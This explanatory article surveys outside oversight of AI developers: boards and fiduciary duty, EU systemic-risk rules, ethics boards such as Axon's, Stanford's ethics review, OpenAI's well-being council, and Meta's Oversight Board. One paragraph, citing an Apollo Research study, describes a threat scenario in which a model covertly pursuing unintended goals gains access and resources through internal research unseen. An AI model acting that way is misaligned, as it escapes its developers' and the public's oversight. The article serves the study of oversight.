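# Outside oversight of AI developers: boards, trusts, evaluators and the public

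## What outside oversight of an AI developer means

Outside oversight of an AI developer means that people who are neither its managers nor its staff advise, check or restrain the company. It ranges from an ethics panel that meets a few times a year to a committee that can stop a product from going on sale. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments regulate some of what these companies do, but much of the other oversight is voluntary, meaning that the company set up the overseeing body, wrote its rules and often pays for it.

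### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, until it has absorbed a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and keep testing it until it meets their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updates.

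Deployment often begins inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Public release may come later, but they expect some of the most advanced systems never to leave the company. The internal version may lack safeguards that the public version has, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research. Their main worry is that a model covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend could gain access and resources through that research before anyone outside knows it exists. They offered this as a threat scenario and conceded that outsiders knew little about actual internal use.

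An outsider could step in at several points along this path. Before training, an adviser can question the research agenda. Between training and internal use, an evaluator can test the model. For this stage, Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated oversight board and a document for selected staff and government agencies that describes the system's capabilities and safeguards. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider the moment before public release decisive because the company can still fix, delay or stop the product. After release, outsiders can track incidents and press for changes. They have less room to do the latter if the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them.

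*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that pharmaceutical companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, when the risks are least understood. Internal use of an AI model produces no comparable signal, and there are no customers yet who could report problems. Overseers whose mandate starts at public release may therefore miss months in which the company is already using the model.

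### Boards, fiduciary duty and public benefit corporations

Company law already places the board of directors above management. Anthropic is governed by the law of Delaware, a US state, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the board's direction. The board oversees long-term strategy and hires and fires the senior executives. Shareholders elect the directors and can normally vote them out, with or without cause. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so in practice they can have less power over the executives than the law gives them.

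Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for those they serve rather than for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, a corporate law guide that the state of Delaware publishes, divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, and taking no private advantage. Care means making informed decisions and reading management's papers critically. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly.

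Directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety, but they must ultimately justify it as good for the corporation and its stockholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside counsel.

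The public benefit corporation form gives directors more freedom but gives outsiders hardly any means of enforcement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its certificate or bylaws require more. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $2 billion. People who own no shares cannot sue under this provision, even if the company's model has harmed them.

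### Systemic risk

Outsiders ask for a say mostly because of large harms. Policymakers speak of systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models. In the European Commission's text of the European Union's AI Act, *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance into products that other firms build on the model.

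High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also classify a model by its own decision.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model used only inside the company for such work might therefore fall outside the systemic-risk category. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, so the size of this gap is debatable.

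The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines systemic risks differently from the EU, as those that result from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. A criminal's use of a model for a vast cyberattack would fall under "malicious use" in the report, but could count as a systemic risk under the EU's definition.

### Two meanings of "human perspectives"

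People who call for human perspectives in the oversight of AI may want people, rather than AI systems, to keep the final say. Or they may want the people who have that say to represent more than the company's founders, staff and investors.

Suppose a developer's three founders personally approve every release. People are in charge, but only the founders have a say. Now suppose the founders survey 50,000 people in forty countries, turn the answers into rules for releases, and let an AI system apply the rules without human sign-off. The rules draw on a wide range of views, but no person makes the final decision.

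Delaware law requires every company director to be a natural person, which formally keeps humans in control at the top. Those directors may still exercise little judgment of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, and a director who approves a release on the strength of an AI-written summary could fall into it. Delaware law also does not require a board to represent a broad range of people, because it leaves further qualifications for directors to the company's certificate and bylaws. Schuett and colleagues observe that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most, many of them in historically marginalised communities. They want members of an ethics board to differ in gender, race and geography, partly because a more varied group is more likely to spot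 new kinds of risk.

### Five questions to ask of any outside body

The name of an outside body says little about its strength, since a "board" may have no power beyond giving advice. Five questions are more revealing:

1. Who appoints its members, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see?
4. What may they decide?
5. What may they publish?

The company often picks an oversight body's initial members, but who picks their successors matters more over time. Schuett and colleagues argue that a body is more independent if it fills its own vacancies, because a company that fills them can gradually change the body's direction. They would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. The drawback of this independence is that a badly chosen group can perpetuate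 itself.

Pay involves a similar trade-off. Unpaid members can seldom give the work much time, and members paid by the company may hesitate to offend it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between the industry and audit work. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the company under review.

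The information members may see limits everything else they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a developer keeps to its safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The paper sorts the possible evidence into four kinds: structural (organisation charts and public statements), procedural (internal reports and system documentation), operational (staff interviews and outside inquiries) and technical (codebases and monitoring systems). A reviewer who sees only the structural evidence learns how the company intends to govern itself, but has to trust the company about the rest.

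Outsiders can have several kinds of power over a developer's decisions. Advisers give opinions that management can ignore. Inspectors examine systems, documents and staff and report what they find, but the company chooses what to do about it. They include embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Those who elect directors influence decisions indirectly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, influences who sits on the board, but the directors make the decisions. Delaware lets a company give one class of shares the right to choose some of the directors, and then only the holders of those shares can remove those directors without cause. A veto blocks a particular act. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with OpenAI, can halt a release.

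Even a binding decision has limited force. If the body is a separate organisation, its power over the company usually rests on a contract, and Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach. Advisers can apply informal pressure by resigning in public or publishing an opinion that sets off protests among employees or shareholders. An inspector with deep access and freedom to publish may well have more influence than a committee that can veto a release but hears of it only the day before.

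The public may see nothing from a review, a bare acknowledgement that it took place, or a detailed report with follow-up actions. Developers have good reason to ask for some redactions, since a full account of security weaknesses would help attackers. But Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Silence from an outside body is therefore hard to interpret, because its members may have found nothing wrong or may lack permission to say what they found.

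### The case for outside oversight, and the case against

The most common argument for outside oversight is that commercial pressure can lead a developer to take more risk. A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and new investors may push it further towards profit. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Internal safety staff feel the same pressure, because their employer sets their budget and can dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues liken a company that assesses itself to a student "checking their own homework", and point to the poor record of self-assessment in other industries.

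Companies also have blind spots that have nothing to do with greed. Their methods may miss risks that no single team owns, or overweight dangers that come easily to mind. Outsiders can notice what insiders have grown used to, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which staff performed better when they expected an audit. That research comes from other fields, so a similar effect at AI companies is plausible but not demonstrated.

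Another argument for outside oversight is that AI affects people who are not customers. A buyer who distrusts a model can choose another one, but a hospital patient whose records leak after an AI-assisted cyberattack has no such choice, nor does a worker whose occupation disappears. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders receive the benefits and bear the risks of outcomes they can do little to scrutinise or contest. The argument concerns fairness as well as safety, so it would hold even if the company's engineers never made a mistake. It supports outside oversight only if the overseers answer in some way to the people affected, which a panel of eminent experts may not do.

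Opponents first object that oversight slows developers down. Reviews take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, a burden that is heaviest for small companies. A part-time board that needs a large quorum, or cannot call an urgent meeting, may fail to act in time. The technology also changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews.

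The risk of leaks is a serious objection to outside oversight, because every person with access to a model's weights or security arrangements is another route for theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, by their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to reach data stored by the bank Capital One. The count shows that the danger is real, but it isn't a rate, and it covers all third parties, not just reviewers. Banks and cloud providers still routinely undergo outside security reviews, and they limit the risk by vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and keeping sensitive papers in supervised rooms.

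Expertise is scarce too. The people best able to judge a frontier model often work for a frontier developer, and independent outsiders need time to learn how a company operates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could pool their specialists, which would reduce the shortage but not eliminate it.

Blurred responsibility is harder to prevent through design. Schuett and colleagues warn that staff may do a risk assessment less thoroughly if they know an outside board will check it, and that the board may be capable of only a quick sanity check. Delaware law can add to the problem because it protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert the company selected with reasonable care. A favourable outside review may therefore shield those directors from blame for a release that goes wrong. Schuett and colleagues would use clear expectations and suitable incentives to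 keep staff thorough. In practice, that means deciding before the review who is responsible for a mistake that everyone misses.

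## Advisory ethics boards and ethics review panels

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Nearly all of these boards can only advise. In 2023, the researchers knew of only one whose decisions bound the company, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on what content stays on Facebook and Instagram.

### What a board could work on

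The most ambitious job that Schuett and colleagues suggest for an ethics board is advising the company's directors on strategy. The ethics board could press for more safety research, argue that the company should not make its models more capable faster than it learns to control them, or question a merger or a military contract. Such advice can change what the company builds. But the directors have to want it and know enough about AI risk to use it. They also need an executive, such as a chief risk officer, whom they can hold responsible for acting on it.

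A board could also set rules for how the company releases its models. One option is staged release, in which the company publishes a small version and holds back larger ones until it has seen whether people misuse the first. OpenAI first used this approach for GPT-2, an early language model. Another option is to keep the model on the company's own servers and give customers access only through a programming interface, so that the company can check who they are and cut off abusers. Research papers need similar rules, because attackers can learn from them as well as from products.

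Members could do more detailed work on individual risk assessments by pointing out hazards missing from the company's list, challenging its estimates of likelihood and severity, trying to bypass a safety filter, or commissioning an outside test. They could also review the company's whole risk management system, interviewing the responsible staff and comparing what they do with the written policy. Schuett and colleagues expect this review to add little where an internal audit department already does it, but a lot where there is no such department. Such a review takes expertise that most ethics board members lack, and more time than part-time members have.

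Many AI companies publish ethical principles that are too vague to settle a dispute, so an ethics board could interpret them. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Google's principle "be socially beneficial", which a board might read as ruling out the release of a model that criminals could easily misuse. Interpreting the principles would reduce risk only if staff take them seriously. If the principles exist mainly for public relations, interpreting them adds to what critics call ethics washing.

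The board's remaining role is to serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the head of the project wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. A trusted board member could take the case to the directors or tell the engineer where to get legal help. Because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, dangerous technical details are less likely to spread than if the engineer went to a newspaper. Such reports would also give the board information that management might never volunteer. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but warn that a clumsy board could easily make things worse.

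### Structure, members, rules and money

A company can form its ethics board from its own employees or contract with a separate organisation. Employees know whom to ask and how the company works, but senior management can disband an internal board at any time, and a member who opposes a profitable launch may be passed over for promotion. An external board has more freedom to object, and it could build up expertise by serving several companies. However, it learns less about the company's daily work. To make up for this, Schuett and colleagues suggest that some of its members could sit in on project meetings, or that the board could invite engineers to its own meetings. They doubt that many companies would accept an independent board, because it would weaken their control.

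Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. A large board can take on more cases, while a small one agrees more easily but is affected more by one member's conflict of interest. The researchers want the board to have technical, ethical and legal knowledge, and think seniority matters most where a board can only advise, because directors are more likely to listen to senior members. Famous members attract publicity, which may be why a company wants them. The first appointments are the most important, and a special formation committee will often choose better than busy directors would.

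None of the external boards in the study seemed to require full-time work. An hour or two a week may be enough time to comment on a set of principles, but it is hardly enough to study a frontier model before release.

Voting rules can decide whether the board produces any advice at all. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if seven attend and the rules require only a majority of those present, four are enough. A high threshold makes it harder for the board to object, and because management does not need the board's consent, a project can go ahead if the board cannot agree. If a contract gives the board binding powers, the company will probably want a way to override it. Schuett and colleagues mention a clause that would let the company's directors do so if they reach the same voting majority that the board did.

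An ethics board usually gets both its money and its information from the company. To make the board less financially dependent, Schuett and colleagues suggest paying for it indirectly, for example through a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Biased information is harder to prevent. Management can withhold facts, delay them, or bury them in long documents, while whistleblowers may exaggerate problems. To correct for this, the board can compare several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees, but this takes more time than part-time members have.

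Schuett and colleagues argue from general reasoning about corporate governance and a few cases, and don't claim to have measured how much any of these choices lowers risk. They concede that other parts of a company could do anything an ethics board does, but see the board as an extra layer of defence worth adding when the stakes are high.

### What happened to two early boards

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted little more than a week in 2019. It had eight members, planned to meet four times a year and meant to publish a summary of its discussions. According to Schuett and colleagues, two of the appointments were controversial and led to petitions inside the company. Employees published a protest under the name Googlers Against Transphobia, and one member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Google then closed the council before it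 had advised on anything. The council failed because of its appointments, so its voting rules and access to information were never tested. A formation committee that consulted staff beforehand might have noticed the problem, though it could not have made everyone agree on who should serve.

The more instructive case is Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had 11 members and ran for three years. The board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting attended, so a member who attended both received $15,000, plus travel expenses. The Policing Project supplied staff, did research and drafted the board's reports. The board published two reports, and the 2019 report stressed public engagement and transparency.

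In June 2022 Axon announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, the company had not consulted its ethics board first, and nine of the board's 11 members publicly resigned. The resignations effectively ended the board. Later that year Axon introduced a successor, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which has 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain and gives feedback on a limited number of products.

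Axon's board had money and staff, but the company could still bypass it with a single announcement. Members can resign in protest only once, and afterwards the company can pick new advisers and again decide what to show them. A charter requiring Axon to consult the board before announcing any new weapon would have addressed this particular failure.

### Ethics review as a condition of going ahead

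A duty to consult is stronger if the project cannot start until the consultation is over. Universities already work this way with research on human subjects. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve a study before researchers collect data from participants. Under federal guidance, however, these boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Much AI research involves no human participants, so the boards often decline to review it.

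Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year. They attached the review to the grant programme of an AI institute at the university, because researchers who need no other permission still need money. It works as follows:

1. Researchers add a statement to their grant application. It sets out the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, along with principles for reducing those risks and the specific design decisions that follow from them.
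2. The institute judges the applications on their scientific merit and passes on those it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One comes from its broad field and the other brings a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5, which the researchers do not see, and write comments, which they do.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects straight away and asks the other teams to respond.
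5. The chairs of the panel exchange messages with those teams, or meet them, until a workable plan emerges. The panel then sends its recommendation to the institute, which releases the money.

Researchers cannot skip the review, but the panel's advice is not binding. The institute kept the final decision and could in principle fund a project against that advice. It did not face that choice in the first year, because the panel eventually supported all 41 proposals it reviewed, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. The panel asked all six of the large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and three of the seed projects went through more than one round.

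One of the large projects proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing the system with diverse groups, and consulting experts in educational equity. Another team wanted to detect stress in workers, but an oppressive employer could use the technology for surveillance. After two exchanges with the panel, the team promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy protections and why they mattered. Those explanations might influence other researchers, but an employer could still ignore them.

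Early on, applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues required them to say what they would do about it. Company staff who want a project approved are also tempted to argue that dangers are unlikely, and a company could easily copy this small change of wording.

The panel often saw risks that the researchers had missed. It raised new issues for 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that it cleared without asking for a response. In a survey covering 23 of the 35 projects, 58% of the researchers who answered said the process had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a response. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who had not been asked for a response would do so only if it was required.

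Follow-up interviews covering 15 projects suggest a more modest effect. Four interviewees could name a concrete change, and one of them was considering turning the whole project into a study of privacy. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected one, and five thought the review had changed nothing in their design. The remaining interviewee said it might have, but the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

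These results are encouraging for a first year, but they are weak evidence that the review reduces harm. The researchers who were reviewed judged its influence on themselves afterwards, and nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand. Some had chosen this grant programme because of the review, and researchers on a third of the projects did not answer the survey. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. In addition, changing a project's design does not necessarily make it safer.

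Other ethics reviews of AI research come later or require less. AI conferences review a paper's ethics when it is finished, after the researchers have chosen their data and methods, and they seldom reject one. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Public funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants about the broader impact of their work. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that the wording of such requirements tends to emphasize public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harm. Stanford asks applicants about harm directly on its form, and its panel can send back an evasive answer.

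### Could a company do this before a large training run?

Companies can review research for its wider effects. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 that considers communities and societies as well as individual participants, and Bernstein and colleagues took it as a model. They suggest that a company could tie its review to a resource that teams compete for, such as permission to hire. At a frontier developer, the obvious resource is computing power. A team that wanted a large block of chips would state what it expected the model to do, whom it might harm and which safeguards would be ready in time. The company would not assign the chips until a panel had finished its review.

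Panel review could work much as it does at Stanford for the many mid-sized research projects inside a developer. The teams are separate from the people who allocate the chips, a delay to one project does not threaten the business, and the panel can suggest changes while they are still easy to make.

The company's main training run is a harder case. Stanford's institute has no great stake in any single proposal, whereas the executives who would receive the panel's advice on a flagship model have usually built the company's plans around it. Stanford's panel never recommended against a project, so its record is no guide here. The reviewers would also need protection. Stanford keeps whoever writes the first comments anonymous to avoid damaging relations between colleagues, and an employee who questions the chief executive's favourite project has more to lose than a professor. Outside members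 would help, but the company would have to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets.

Timing is also a difficulty, because nobody can say for certain before training what a model will be able to do, and some dangerous capabilities may appear only as models grow. A single review at the start would therefore miss much of the risk. Stanford re-examines its projects once a year, which is too slow for a training run that lasts weeks or months. A company would need to schedule tests during training, with the panel reviewing the results, and another review before its own staff start using the model. It would also have to decide in advance which results should stop the run, so that the panel would not have to argue for a halt while expensive chips stood idle.

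### Company committees and OpenAI's well-being council

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have both used internal committees. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues described DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw the company's human rights policy and had played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Microsoft's committee on AI ethics, known as AETHER, had 20 members, advised the company's leadership and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Management can reshape or dissolve an internal committee without announcing it, so these descriptions may no longer be accurate in 2026. Meta's Oversight Board is external, but its binding power covers social media posts, not the release of AI models.

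In October 2025 OpenAI introduced an advisory council of researchers in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. Members meet with the company regularly. Before the formal launch, OpenAI had consulted some of them on parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to word a message to parents whose child seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says that the council will advise on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

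The first serious disagreement began hours after OpenAI introduced the council, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman had not warned the council or his own employees. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025 and later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

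The council's views on adult mode are known only through the press. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, that members had already expressed strong reservations when they met the company's representatives in January 2026 and learned that OpenAI was going ahead anyway. They were furious and objected unanimously. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways into the sexual chats. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal attributes its account of the meeting to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says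 the council has eight members, while a later version of OpenAI's own page lists six.

The worry about minors had a factual basis. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to the same Journal article, and roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, up to 12 million minors could have been misclassified. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

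In early March OpenAI delayed the launch, saying that other products had priority but that it still intended to release the feature. On March 26 it put the plan on hold indefinitely. According to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, the company wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before going ahead.

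The council got the result it wanted about two months after OpenAI had told it that the decision was made, but it is much less clear that the council caused it. The Star's report attributes the pressure to employees, who doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and to investors, who saw a risk to the company's reputation and little commercial gain. The Next Web also mentions advisers. OpenAI was dropping other side projects too, including its Sora video app, and had not solved the problem of age estimation. The council's warnings may have helped employees who already had doubts to argue their case, especially once the warnings appeared in the press. But OpenAI had heard those warnings in January and carried on, and it changed its plans only after people with more power over the company had also objected.

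A council that meets only occasionally also needs someone inside the company to follow up on its advice between meetings. OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, Chloe Bakalar, left in July 2026 after less than a year, and The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) reported that the company had no replacement for her. OpenAI says several of its model development teams share the work on ethics.

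## Outside panels whose decisions bind the company

A company can promise in advance to obey an outside panel, as Meta did when it created the Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2026, two of the Board's members argued that AI companies should set up something similar. By then, OpenAI and Microsoft had tried a much narrower version, a panel to decide a single question.

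### How Meta bound itself

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust because paying the members directly would let it stop their pay after an unwelcome ruling. The trust may spend the money only on the Board and never has to return it. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board. The trust set up a company that signs the members' contracts and employs their staff. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) bar the trustees from interfering in cases, but Meta selects the trustees.

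Meta also chose the Board's first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other original members. Since then, a Board committee has looked for candidates, the full Board has voted on them, and the trustees have had 30 days to appoint or reject each one. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years, and should include people from seven regions of the world. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a ruling. These rules are close to those Schuett and colleagues recommend for ethics boards. The Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

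The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) lists the Board's powers and rules out any others. The Board can interpret Meta's content rules, order Meta to allow or remove a post, and reverse a designation such as a warning label for graphic violence. It cannot order Meta to change a recommendation algorithm or delay a product. Private messages and everything on WhatsApp are also outside its remit. The charter can change only if Meta agrees, so the Board cannot expand its own powers.

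### From appeal to published ruling

If Facebook removes a user's post and she loses her appeal inside Meta, she has 15 days to appeal to the Board. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can do the same. A committee of Board members normally has up to 90 days to choose cases, and it favours those that could guide future decisions. Staff assign each case to a panel of five, usually at random, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects.

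The panel reads the user's statement, the history of the case and Meta's reasons. It can consult outside experts and ask Meta for more information. Meta may refuse if it thinks the panel does not reasonably need the information, if sharing it is not technically feasible, or if Meta has legal, privacy or safety concerns. Every panellist must vote. All members of the Board then see the draft ruling, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel. If the ruling contains personal information that someone has not agreed to share, Meta gets about three days to check it for privacy, but it cannot change the substance of the ruling.

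The Board aims to publish its ruling, with reasons and any dissent, within 90 days of announcing the case. Urgent cases take 30 days at most. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law, and it must also look for identical posts in a similar context.

The Oversight Board can only make recommendations about Meta's general policies. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but can reject them. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board found that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up. Meta had to remove that video but did not have to change how it looks for deepfakes.

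Even the word "binding" is disputed. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the rulings look like those of a court but "technically bind no one", because Meta created the Board voluntarily and it exists at Meta's whim. Meta's promise to follow the rulings still has some force, since anyone can read a ruling and check a week later whether the post is still there. The most famous test of that promise came after Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. The Board agreed that he had broken the rules by praising rioters at the US Capitol, but held that the rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension, so Meta had to revisit the penalty.

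### The Board's record

The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* overstated this by saying that Meta had "ultimately implemented" 75% of them, whereas Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* said that Meta had agreed to at least some changes in response to that share. Because the figure combines full and partial adoption, it doesn't show whether Meta accepted the difficult recommendations or mostly the easy ones.

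The Board also decides few cases: 200 in a little over five years, or about 40 a year, out of millions of requests. Critics complain that it is far too slow, and many posts lose most of their audience long before it rules. Defenders argue that a few well-chosen cases can improve the rules for everyone else. But that depends on the Board's recommendations, which Meta is free to reject.

Meta has also kept some of its biggest decisions away from the Board. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the Board called the withdrawal disappointing (Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board*, 2022). In January 2025 Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules without consulting the Board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had justified creating the Board by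 saying the company should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone (Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*). A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the Board's members to resign together (Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*).

The Board continued its work and criticised the changes in public. It later examined Community Notes, Meta's replacement for the fact-checkers, in which users write and rate corrections to each other's posts. Meta publishes only about 6% of the notes that users propose. The Board concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate, and that Meta should not introduce it in certain countries, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*.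 Meta could ignore this advice, even though the policy affected far more posts than all the Board's rulings together.

Funding is another weakness, because Meta can decline to pay more, though it cannot take back what it has paid. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering abandoning the Board, and Engadget learned that Meta had handed over only half of a smaller tranche for 2028. In May Meta added $13 million to keep the Board going through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The new money is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate. These reports don't show that Meta used the funding talks to influence a ruling, but members who want the Board to survive know that Meta decides its next budget.

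### Should AI companies copy it?

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, both members of the Board, think so. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, accept that AI needs legislation but consider it too slow to work alone. They set three requirements for an outside body:

- **Independent and representative overseers.** The body can bind the company, controls its own membership, and draws members from different regions and cultures. The company cannot punish it by withdrawing money.
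- **Outside standards.** The body applies rules that the company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient. These may be the company's own prior commitments or, as at the Oversight Board, international human rights law.
- **Transparency.** The public can read the decisions, learn how the body reached them and see how the company responded.

Yoshino and Lemos would also have members serve fixed, staggered terms and give the body a defined remit that can change with the company's challenges. By these criteria, they find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust far too secretive. The Oversight Board, which they call a work in progress, doesn't fully meet the criteria either, since trustees whom Meta selected can reject its candidates and Meta can block any change to its remit.

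They also have an interest in the matter, because the Board would like to work with AI companies. Some companies have privately signalled that they are open to this, according to Engadget, but the Board's legal documents would have to change first, and by spring 2026 Meta had not agreed. Members have spent years learning about Meta's internal systems, and Meta now competes with the companies they would be advising. Any panel that serves several AI developers would face the same problem with trade secrets. The argument for copying the Board may still be right, but it has several weak points.

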